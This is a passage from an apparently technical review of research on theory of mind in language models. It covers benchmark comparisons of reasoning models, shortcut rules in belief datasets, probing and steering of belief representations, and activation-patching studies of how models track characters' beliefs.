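In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three much larger sets of multiple-choice questions. Hi-ToM uses program-generated stories about people moving objects and leaving rooms. Its questions range from plain facts (order 0) to fourth-order beliefs, and each has 15 options. ToMATO's questions are about what the speakers in a conversation believe, want, feel, intend or know, up to the second order. ToMBench covers a similar range of mental states at the first order. The table gives the percentage correct for the non-reasoning model, then for the reasoning model.

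| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning models scored higher in every pair on ToMBench and lower in every pair on ToMATO, and the results on Hi-ToM were mixed. Gong and colleagues conclude that advances in formal reasoning don't fully carry over to theory of mind.

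Some of these differences are small. Elsewhere in the paper, DeepSeek-V3 scores 66.5% on Hi-ToM and Qwen3-32B without thinking scores 52.5%, which are 3 and 6 points below the figures in the table. Four of the five gaps on ToMATO are 3.3 points or less, so they could partly reflect the same kind of variation. The Hi-ToM gap between the DeepSeek models is far too large for that, and it depends on the order of belief:

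| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 84.6 | 66.7 | 52.9 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 85.0 | 67.9 | 42.1 | 24.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.1 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 100.0 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 |

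The reasoning model scored higher in all five pairs, including the two GPT pairs, both on first-order beliefs, which the Sally and Anne story tests, and on ToMBench's belief questions. The altered stories on which Claude's two modes scored differently also concern first-order beliefs, so the two papers mostly agree where their questions overlap. They disagree because Gong and colleagues included harder nesting, mental states other than belief, and lists of options.

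### Reasoning length and answer options

More reasoning made some models worse on Hi-ToM. o3's score fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest, while effort made little difference on ToMATO and ToMBench. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, compared with 48.1% without the limit. They believe that reasoning at length about other minds adds noise and replaces good initial judgments, because the model can't check its intermediate steps as it could in mathematics.

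The limit on response length may explain part of this. The researchers capped each response at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the cap falls at around 8,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000. Some of those errors may be responses that were cut off before R1 had finished. That would explain why R1 did worst on the fourth-order questions, which produce the longest reasoning, and why forcing an early answer helped Qwen3-8B so much. The cap can't explain all of it, since the reasoning models also did slightly worse on ToMATO, where long responses were less of a problem. OpenAI doesn't disclose o3's reasoning, so its decline is harder to diagnose. Rerunning Hi-ToM with a much higher cap would show how much of the effect comes from the cap.

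The answer format mattered about as much as the length. When Gong and colleagues removed the 15 options and asked for the location directly, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with thinking rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without thinking fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Thinking made Qwen3-8B worse on the multiple-choice version and better on the open one, although the stories and questions were the same. Gong and colleagues found that the reasoning models looked for reasons to pick one of the options instead of working out the answer from the story. Fifteen options also give a model more to write about before it reaches the cap.

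Hiding the answer options until a model had finished thinking improved scores on Hi-ToM but not on the other two benchmarks. Many questions in those two, such as why one child smiles at another, have several reasonable answers, and a model needs to see the options to know which kind of answer is expected.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a further weakness in Hi-ToM when they checked eight theory of mind datasets for shortcuts in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. Suppose Sophia puts a pepper in a blue bottle and leaves, and Lily then moves it to a green pantry. If asked where Sophia thinks Lily thinks the pepper is, a reader can correctly answer "the blue bottle" by naming the pepper's location when Sophia left, without considering Lily at all. This rule, applied to the outermost character in the question, solves 95% of Hi-ToM and 99% of its third- and fourth-order questions. DeepSeek-V3's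 scores hardly fall between first-order and fourth-order questions, which is easier to explain if it was using something like this rule than if it was working through the nested beliefs. Its lead over R1 on the hardest questions is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training damaged theory of mind.

### Training on theory of mind itself

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train models directly on theory of mind questions, and the same shortcuts explain much of the improvement. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, another set of generated stories. The smallest model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 23.8% to 85.8%, compared with 46.2% for GPT-4o, although its training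 included questions only up to the third order.

A model with only 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to have become better than GPT-4o at nested beliefs. As its score on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, its written reasoning became 88% shorter. Only the 7-billion-parameter models kept writing full accounts of who had seen what. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, without any reasoning, usually worked as well as training for reasoning, or better.

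In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on seven combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave. The table shows the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM.

| Training | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
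| Order 4 only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

A model that had learned to reason about beliefs should score lower on questions with more deeply nested beliefs. The untrained model mostly did, but the pattern reversed after training. Training only on fourth-order questions nearly halved the score on first-order ones, which suggests that the model had learned a rule that suits only the complicated questions, not a general skill.

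The gains did not transfer to other tasks. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories not used in training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained model scored 59.2%. Training on FANToM raised accuracy on its yes-or-no questions about false beliefs from 27% to 91.5%. But when the researchers asked the same model to list which characters knew a fact from the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43% before training.

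Zhong and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these failures with more hopeful results. They found shortcuts in Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. These include every dataset that Sarangi and Salam trained on and every one that Lu and colleagues used. Lu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 54.7% to 74.0% on ToMi without training on it, but the model may have carried over a shortcut from its training data rather than a skill.

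Zhong and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on OpenToM, where their checks had found no shortcut. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised its score from 46.4% to 89.1%, compared with 83.1% for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained only on first-order questions improved from 45.7% to 74.3% on second-order ones. When the researchers reversed the right answer by changing a detail, such as "like" to "dislike", accuracy fell by 8 points after reinforcement learning and by 17 after fine-tuning.

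Better training data seems to help, but the gains transferred only modestly to other tests. The model trained on OpenToM gained 43 points on that benchmark, compared with about 3 points on ToMATO (reaching 70.4%) and 9 points on ExploreToM (reaching 71.0%). The ToMATO result is more informative than the ExploreToM result because simple rules can solve most of ExploreToM.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether training on theory of mind changed general reasoning, using 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Mathematics scores stayed the same while belief scores rose a lot. If most of that rise came from shortcuts, however, theory of mind itself may have barely changed, and we would then expect mathematics scores to stay the same even if the two abilities were closely coupled.

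### What uneven gains imply about coupling

The reasoning models led on first-order beliefs but often not on more deeply nested beliefs or on conversations. This counts against the tightest form of coupling, in which one general ability determines both mathematics and theory of mind. If reasoning training improved such an ability, the reasoning models should have led on nearly every test. The results don't show that the two abilities are independent, because the gains on simple beliefs were consistent and at least some of the losses seem to come from token limits and answer options.

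Even if reasoning and theory of mind clearly didn't improve together, that would be little evidence about whether an engineer could remove theory of mind and keep the reasoning. Reasoning training adds to what a model can do, and two abilities can respond differently to it while relying on the same components. For example, on the 240 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, Qwen3-32B answered 49 correctly only with thinking on, 39 only with thinking off, and 58 both ways. Its parameters were the same in both modes, so we can't use these differences to determine which parts of the model the answers depend on.

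Low scores from reasoning models are harder to trust. DeepSeek-R1's 19.6% on fourth-order beliefs looks like the result of successful suppression, but nobody had tried to suppress the ability, and removing the answer options raised the model's overall Hi-ToM score by 14 points. To show that a model had lost theory of mind, a developer would have to test it with and without written steps, with and without answer options, and with an output limit high enough for it to finish.

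## Reading characters' beliefs from a model's activations

A model that answers a question about a character's belief incorrectly may still have worked out what the character believes. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether a character believes a given statement. If the probe predicts correctly on new stories, the activations contain that information in some form, whatever the model answers.

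### How researchers train and test a probe

The founding study on characters' beliefs, by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), used BigToM, a set of stories generated from templates. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which gives four cases with two labels each.

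| Noor | Statement | Does Noor believe it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| misses the swap | almond milk | no | yes |
| misses the swap | oat milk | yes | no |

They fed these texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, without asking it a question. At the last token, they recorded the output of every attention head, a list of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, …. For each head, they trained one probe to predict Noor's belief and another to predict the truth. Each probe multiplies the numbers by weights and adds up the results and a constant *b*, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, then turns the total into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)). Training adjusts the weights and *b* to make *p* high for the "yes" cases and low for the "no" cases, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. They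 then tested the probes on stories not used in training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

This probe is linear because it only adds up weighted numbers, which makes Noor's belief hard to detect. A probe that reads only whether the statement is true gets the two cases in which she saw the swap right and the other two wrong. One that reads only whether she saw the swap also gets only two right, since each version has one "yes" and one "no". Even with both facts, a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, because "almond" would have to count towards "yes" when Noor saw the swap and towards "no" when she missed it, and a single weight can't do both. To score above 75%, the probe needs activations in which the model has already combined the two facts, or some other clue.

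### What high accuracy can hide

A probe could also appear to read characters' beliefs by detecting a particular word. If stories about false beliefs tended to contain "unaware", the probe could sort stories by that word.

A more flexible probe can also learn the task itself. With an extra layer, it could take "almond" and "saw the swap" from the activations and work out Noor's belief, even if the model had never done so. Zhu and colleagues got higher accuracy from probes with an extra layer. The model may store beliefs in a form too complex for a linear probe, or the probes may have done part of the reasoning.

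Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it, which it can do only by memorising each word's label. A selective probe does well on the real task and badly on the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that pure memorisation is the best way to solve such a control, so the control is little like real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. A probe that is bad at memorising could still be good at predicting what a character believes.

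Testing a probe on unfamiliar wording controls for word cues more directly. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) used messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The two messages in a pair differ only in their opening remark, which Kwon wrote in eight versions for each intent. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of remarks and tested it on the eighth. Under the same rules, a classifier that saw only which words a message contained scored 48%, about chance. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. When Kwon used openings with distinctive words and held none out, the probe scored 100% from layer 6 on, so an ordinary test would have made a word cue look like an early grasp of intent.

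### Beliefs in Mistral-7B

Probes could read the true state of affairs from many of Mistral's heads, and the best probe was right 97.8% of the time, averaged over 100 random splits of the stories. Probes for the character's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, and the ten best scored between 76.5% and 78.3%.

Zhu and colleagues tested these ten heads against a baseline of 75%, the highest score a linear probe can reach from the two separate facts alone. All ten passed, but by a small margin, and the researchers picked them from about a thousand heads while correcting for only ten tests. Still, a linear probe with just those two facts would usually score near 50%, so some heads probably do carry a rough combination of them.

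*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this to mean that the model keeps the two perspectives separate and can recognize that someone else's belief differs from its own. The model's answers give little support to this interpretation. Mistral answered 95% of the true-belief questions correctly but only 33% of the false-belief questions, which is worse than guessing between two options.

The researchers then used the probes to steer the model. A probe's weights define a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the probability the probe assigns to "yes". They added such directions to the activations of 16 heads while Mistral wrote its answer. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly and the percentage of scenarios in which it got both versions right.

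| Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Pushing activations along the belief direction alone had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal about the truth overwhelmed its effect. Pushing along the direction in the last row doubled the false-belief score but lowered the true-belief score by ten points, partly because more answers were in an unusable form.

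That direction came from a probe trained to sort all four cases at once. Whether the character saw the change and which statement follows are enough to identify each case, so a linear probe can sort them by reading those two facts separately, with no information about belief. "The character believes this, but it is false" may then amount to "the character missed the change, and this describes the old situation". Adding the direction could make Mistral answer as if every character had missed the change, which would raise false-belief scores and lower true-belief ones. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the same method raised the false-belief score from 47% to 74% and cut the true-belief score from 73% to 63%, while the share of scenarios with both right barely changed, from 37% to 38%.

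The direction is unlikely to depend only on the words "does not see". The BigToM story includes a statement that Noor does not see the swap, whereas in ToMi the character simply leaves the room. Directions found on BigToM still raised Mistral's false-belief score on ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%. However, they could represent having missed something rather than believing something.

In at least three of the published examples, the unsteered model chose the wrong answer letter but described the character's belief correctly, so steering corrected only the letter. For example, when asked whether a chef believes his tomatoes are ripe or crushed, the unsteered Mistral picked the letter for "crushed" and then wrote that he believes they are ripe.

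### Model size, fine-tuning and prompts

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the method to six models from the Llama-2 family and six from Pythia. They used the same stories but probed the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to.

The true state was easy to read from every model's activations, with 95% accuracy even in the smallest Pythia, which has 70 million parameters. For characters' beliefs, accuracy rose with model size, reaching about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and about 60% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which was trained on far less text. Further training after the base stage helped small models more, adding up to 29 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 26 for a similar Pythia, but almost nothing for the largest Llama-2. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had found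 that instruction tuning improved models' answers, and these results show a benefit in the activations too.

As a control, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. These probes scored at chance, and the researchers conclude that the real probes capture structured beliefs, not spurious correlations. The control can't support that conclusion because a chance score was almost guaranteed. No probe can predict random labels for stories it has never seen. In Hewitt and Liang's version, words from training reappear in the test, so a probe can score above chance by memorising their labels. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any word cue, so the control can't show whether the real probes relied on one. A better check was to keep only the directions along which the activations vary most. This left the probes with far fewer weights, and so less room to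 memorise, but they kept most of their accuracy.

The researchers also changed the prompt in four ways. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or a second statement from another story, made characters' beliefs harder to read. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story was meant to help but also lowered accuracy. Only spelling out the character's original belief raised it. Probes for the true state stayed at about 95% accuracy or above under all four changes. So when a small change to a story leads a model to a wrong answer, the error may begin well before the model generates the answer.

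Bortoletto and colleagues compared Zhu's probe-based steering method with a simpler one that needs no probe. For the simpler method, they gave the model each story with a right and a wrong completion, averaged the difference in activations, and added the result to the residual stream while the model answered. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which Llama-2 got both versions right.

| Llama-2 model | No steering | Probe directions | Average difference |
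|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 44 | 44 | 54 |
| 7 billion, chat | 55 | 57 | 57 |
| 13 billion | 35 | 35 | 66 |
| 13 billion, chat | 47 | 59 | 91 |
| 70 billion | 78 | 78 | 95 |
| 70 billion, chat | 56 | 59 | 89 |

The gains in the larger models are impressive, and the same vectors also helped on questions about actions and on questions that require inferring a belief from an action. But without steering, the smallest model scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together, in all three kinds of question. It was probably choosing answers by their position and ignoring the story, so its improvement may only mean that steering stopped it from doing this.

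### An intent that the reply ignores

Noor's belief is about a pitcher of milk, whereas Kwon's probes identify what a user wants from the model. When the message stated this intent, the probes detected it with 100% accuracy in all six models tested. When the intent had to be inferred, for instance from a remark that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother, their accuracy was 87 to 95%, compared with 65% from the message's words alone.

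The models' replies often failed to respect this intent. When someone only wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B offered unrequested feedback in 35% of its replies. Steering raised the share of replies that respected the intent from 65% to 98%. Two other models had a similar gap, but the remaining three already respected the intent at least 82% of the time. Kwon also read the intent from the activations of two base models with 99% accuracy, so instruction tuning had not created this representation.

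This is the clearest case of a model representing something about a person's mind without acting on it. But the evidence comes from a single-author preprint, and whether a reply ignores the person's intent is partly a matter of taste, since someone showing off a birdhouse may welcome feedback. Representing a wish for praise is also very different from representing a false belief separately from the truth.

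### Tracking interacting agents

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller networks, but the researchers knew exactly what there was for the networks to represent. They built pairs of artificial agents, each a simple machine with a few hidden states. An agent receives a symbol from its partner, sends one back and may change state. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol in the exchange.

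An ideal observer of such an exchange would keep a running estimate of which state each agent is in. Linear probes recovered these estimates almost perfectly from the network's last layer (R² of at least 0.992). The network represented its estimates for the two agents in separate parts of its activations. When the researchers replaced its estimate for one agent with the one a different history would have produced, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those implied by the new estimate. For some other pairs of agents, the researchers could not steer the network's predictions this way.

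An observer needs far fewer numbers to track each agent separately than to track every combination of their states. In one set-up with *N* agents, separate tracking takes 8*N* numbers and joint tracking takes 9^*N* − 1, which for five agents is 40 and 59,048. With three to five agents, the networks' activations closely matched separate tracking.

So a network trained only to predict can learn to track each agent on its own, which gives some support to Kosinski's idea that belief tracking is a by-product of prediction. But these "beliefs" are the network's estimates of an agent's hidden state. The agents have no beliefs about the world that could be mistaken, so nothing corresponds to Sally's error about the marble. Ehrlich and colleagues have not yet shown this in a language model trained on ordinary text.

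### From readable to used

Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) checks for this by training a model on a task that never requires some feature, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, and then probing for that feature. If the probe finds it, the probe's accuracy can't be evidence that the model uses the feature.

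*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found such a mismatch with beliefs. In texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished the believed colour from the real one. But the component there that controlled answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about reality almost as strongly. The model selected between belief and reality elsewhere, as later work on tracing the computation step by step describes.

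Kwon's results for Qwen2.5-3B show a similar mismatch across layers. Without steering, 65% of replies respected the wish for recognition.

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Replies that respect the intent when steered at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 60% |
| 24 | 100% | 67% |
| 28 | 99% | 100% |
| 33 | 98% | 88% |

The intent was perfectly readable at layer 24, but steering there had almost no effect. Kwon points out that this may be common even for features a model acts on, so the delay alone doesn't prove that the model discards the intent.

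Successful steering is better evidence than a successful probe that a model uses a direction in its activations, because it shows that changing the activations changes the answer. It still doesn't show what the direction represents. The average-difference vectors of Bortoletto and colleagues separate right completions from wrong ones, so they may represent something as general as "choose the answer that fits the story". This would explain why they also improved scores on true-belief questions and on control stories in which nothing relevant had changed. A vector that only made the model favor the character's belief over the facts should not have improved those scores.

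Kwon's direction also had effects beyond those its name describes. Adding it to messages in which the sender had asked for blunt criticism cut the share of replies with feedback from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another. None of 48 random directions of the same strength had as large an effect, but the strongest fell short by only one reply in a test of 24 messages. A probe also identified fairly well whether someone with a problem wanted sympathy or a solution, but some random directions changed the replies more than the learned direction for that intent did.

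No method reliably finds the direction that controls an answer. Bortoletto and colleagues got much better results with average differences in activations than with probe directions, but in Kwon's study average differences failed where a probe direction from a later layer succeeded. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

### What a probe can tell a developer about suppression

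A model can score poorly on theory-of-mind questions and still have the ability to answer them. Mistral, which had not been trained to suppress this ability, answered only a third of BigToM's false-belief questions correctly, but adding a fixed direction to 16 attention heads doubled its score. When the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model had to infer a belief from an action, it got both versions right in 31% of scenarios, and in 87% once the researchers added vectors computed from another kind of question. A developer who had trained a better model down to Mistral's original score might therefore call the suppression a success even though the ability could remain.

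Users of a closed model can't steer it because they don't have access to its activations, but they can write prompts. In Kwon's experiment, when the prompt included an explicit instruction about the sender's intent, 93% of replies respected that intent, nearly as many as with steering. A vaguer hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure from 65% to 45%, so testing a single prompt isn't enough here either.

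Zhu and colleagues changed Mistral's answers about beliefs without affecting its general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, was 57.5% before steering and 57.7% after. This is encouraging for selective suppression, but the steering improved the model's answers about false beliefs. Suppressing that ability might do more damage, which researchers have to test separately by disabling components.

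A developer who wants to know whether training has removed belief tracking would need to probe the model before and after training. The second test would need a newly trained probe, because the information may have moved to directions that the old one doesn't read. Even if the new linear probe fails, the information could still be there in a more complex form.

A successful probe would be ambiguous too. To answer ordinary questions about the Noor story, a model has to keep track of what was in the pitcher and whether she saw the swap. A flexible probe could compute her belief from those facts even if the model no longer did, and removing them would also damage the model's reading comprehension. It makes more sense to compare several linear probes. If suppression has worked, the accuracy of the probe for Noor's belief should fall towards 50%, while the probes for what was in the pitcher and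 what she saw stay accurate.

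## Tracing how a model computes what a character believes

A probe can detect Noor's belief in a model's activations, and steering can change the model's answer, but neither shows how the model computes that belief from the story. To find that out, researchers trace how information moves between words and layers. Their main method is activation patching. They replace some activations from one run of the model with those from another and see how the answer changes.

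### How activation patching works

Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer in one text, and the model answers "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. In another text, David fills the bottle instead. The question is still about Bob, whom this text never mentions, so the model answers "unknown". Researchers rerun the David text, but at one layer they replace the activations for "David" with those for "Bob" from the other run. If the answer changes to "beer", the new activations carry something that the answer depends on.

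This shows where the information is but not what it is. To find out what it is, researchers write down an algorithm they think the model follows and use it to predict the result of each patch. They change one variable in the algorithm and note its new answer, then patch the activations they think hold that variable and note the model's new answer. The share of cases in which the two answers match is the interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 1 means the answers matched in every case, although a different algorithm might have given the same predictions.

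Researchers can also patch only part of the activations. Let *h*ₒ be the list of numbers from the original run, *h*꜀ the list from the other run, and *P* a projection onto a few chosen directions. The patched list is

*h*ₙₑw = *P h*꜀ + (*I* − *P*) *h*ₒ

The patched activation takes its values along the chosen directions from the other run and is otherwise unchanged. Finding the right directions requires some training, which may instead find directions that change the answer when patched but play no part in the model's normal processing.

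*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a demanding standard for claiming to have found a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should hold on new examples. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier warnings that patching results depend on which texts researchers compare, how much they replace at once and how they score the outcome.

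### Two characters and two drinks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how a model tracks beliefs. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. The prompt also states that characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or could observe, and that otherwise the answer is "unknown".

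According to the researchers, the model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a label meaning "first of its kind", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get one meaning "second". The model then answers the question in two retrieval steps, which the researchers call lookbacks.

In a lookback, the model copies a piece of information to two places in the text. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word alongside content that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, sits at a later word. An attention head turns the activations at the later word into a list of numbers *q* and those at the earlier word into a list *k*, both of length *d*. The weight it puts on the earlier word is proportional to exp(*q*·*k* / √*d*). When the pointer matches the address, *q*·*k* is large, so the head attends to the earlier word and copies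 its content to the later one.

The binding lookback finds the label of the right drink. At the word "beer", the model stores the labels of Bob and the bottle as an address, along with the label "first drink". When the question asks what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the final token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". These copies match the address at "beer", so attention retrieves the label "first drink". The answer lookback then uses this label as a pointer to retrieve the word "beer".

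A language model processes the story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that storing addresses next to information that might be needed is therefore more useful than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

The table shows where they found each piece of information in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| Information | Location in the text | Layers |
|---|---|---|
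| Order labels of the characters and containers | The words for them in the story | 20–34 |
| Address and drink label for the binding lookback | The words for the drinks | 33–38 |
| Drink label, used as a pointer | The final token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself, as the answer lookback fetches it | The final token | 52–56 |

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories. The most convincing experiment concerns the pointer. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the answer to the question about Carla's cup is "coffee". In the paired story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the answer is the first drink, "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the final token from the paired story into the original. After layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations held the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the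 answer became "beer", which is the answer to neither question but is the first drink in the original story. The activations at those layers must therefore have carried something like "the first drink".

To test the binding step, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences in the story, so each drink word kept its meaning but got a different label. When they patched the activations at the drink words from the reordered story into the original, the model's answer switched to the other drink, most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

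They also tested a case in which the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay the same. Swapping the labels of the characters and containers early enough should change the pointer and the address together, so that they still match. The answer mostly did stay the same. When they held the activations at the drink words fixed so that only the pointer changed, the model gave the other drink.

Eighty pairs are enough to establish the effect for stories like these. If a patch works in 80 cases out of 80, the true success rate is at least 96% with 95% confidence, since 0.05^(1/80) is about 0.96. But the sample can't show whether the effect holds for other kinds of stories.

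### When one character can see the other

In the basic story, Bob has no belief about what Carla put in her cup. Prakash and colleagues then added the sentences "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and "Carla cannot observe Bob's actions". Now Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee, while Carla still has no belief about the bottle.

They propose that the model handles this with a visibility lookback. It creates a label for the relation between the two characters and places one copy at the sentence about who can see whom and another at the words that follow. When the two copies match, attention retrieves information about Carla, which the model can use to answer a question about Bob.

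To test this, the researchers took activations from a story in which the character could see the other's actions and patched them into one in which the character could not. Patching only the visibility sentences changed the answer at layers 10 to 23. Patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only patching both places together changed it. We would expect this if the model compares two copies of a label at those layers, because a new copy in one place would not match the old copy in the other.

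The information this lookback retrieves is less clear. The researchers think it retrieves Carla's order label, which the model could then use to find her drink. When they stopped the second visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, the patch worked less well, which fits this idea. But they acknowledge that they can't settle the question using stories with only two characters.

### Other models and stories

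Prakash and colleagues first tested 15 models and kept the three that got more than 80% of questions right both with and without visibility sentences: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Patching showed the same sequence of steps in all three. The instruction-tuned Qwen model got 96% right without visibility sentences and 91% with them, while its base version got 87% and 43%. The visibility step may therefore depend more on later training than the binding step does, although instruction tuning could also have helped the model follow the rules in the prompt.

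When stories had three characters and three containers, all three models did well without visibility sentences, but none was consistently right with them. The researchers checked the mechanism only in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using only the stories without visibility sentences, and found that it was the same.

They also patched Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, which includes the story of Noor and the pitcher. In one test, the right answer was "almond milk", the second thing in the pitcher. They replaced the final token's activations with those from an unrelated story, where the right answer was "thrilling plot", the first state mentioned in that story. Patching at the middle layers changed the model's answer to "oat milk", the first thing in Noor's pitcher. The table compares the layers at which each patch worked.

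| Patch | Restaurant stories | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, switching to the other answer in the same story | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Final token, switching to the answer from the other story | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentences only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Words after the visibility sentences only | after 31 | after 26 |

The layers are similar, but the directions that carry the information differ significantly between the two sets of stories. The researchers call the BigToM results preliminary, partly because they couldn't repeat every experiment on BigToM's less regular stories. Because the directions differ, an engineer who tried to suppress the computation by removing the directions found in the restaurant stories might leave it working in Noor's story.

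*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) extends these methods to beliefs about beliefs and to two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Besides patching, it blocks attention from the question to one paragraph of the story. It counts the paragraph as critical if the log-probability of the model's original answer drops by more than 1, which puts the probability below 37% of its previous value. It separately analyses questions that a shortcut can solve, such as those where the outermost character's own belief gives the right answer.

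### Limits of the restaurant stories

No character in the restaurant stories believes anything false, although Prakash and colleagues present their findings as an account of false belief. Each character fills a different container and nobody changes the contents later, so Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no belief about it. Only the BigToM experiments, which are preliminary, include characters who are wrong.

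The stories also spell out much that a model would normally have to infer. The prompt explains how beliefs form, and the visibility sentences state who can observe whom. In the Sally story, by contrast, a reader has to infer that Sally did not see the marble move because she had left the room. The restaurant stories also follow four templates with interchangeable names, containers and drinks, and the model may rely on order labels partly because the text is so regular.

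The researchers patched only stories the model had answered correctly. This excluded few cases for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was right more than 92% of the time, but it means we don't know what goes wrong when a model fails. The pointer and address might be badly matched, or the model might be using a different method.

### Is the mechanism specific to minds?

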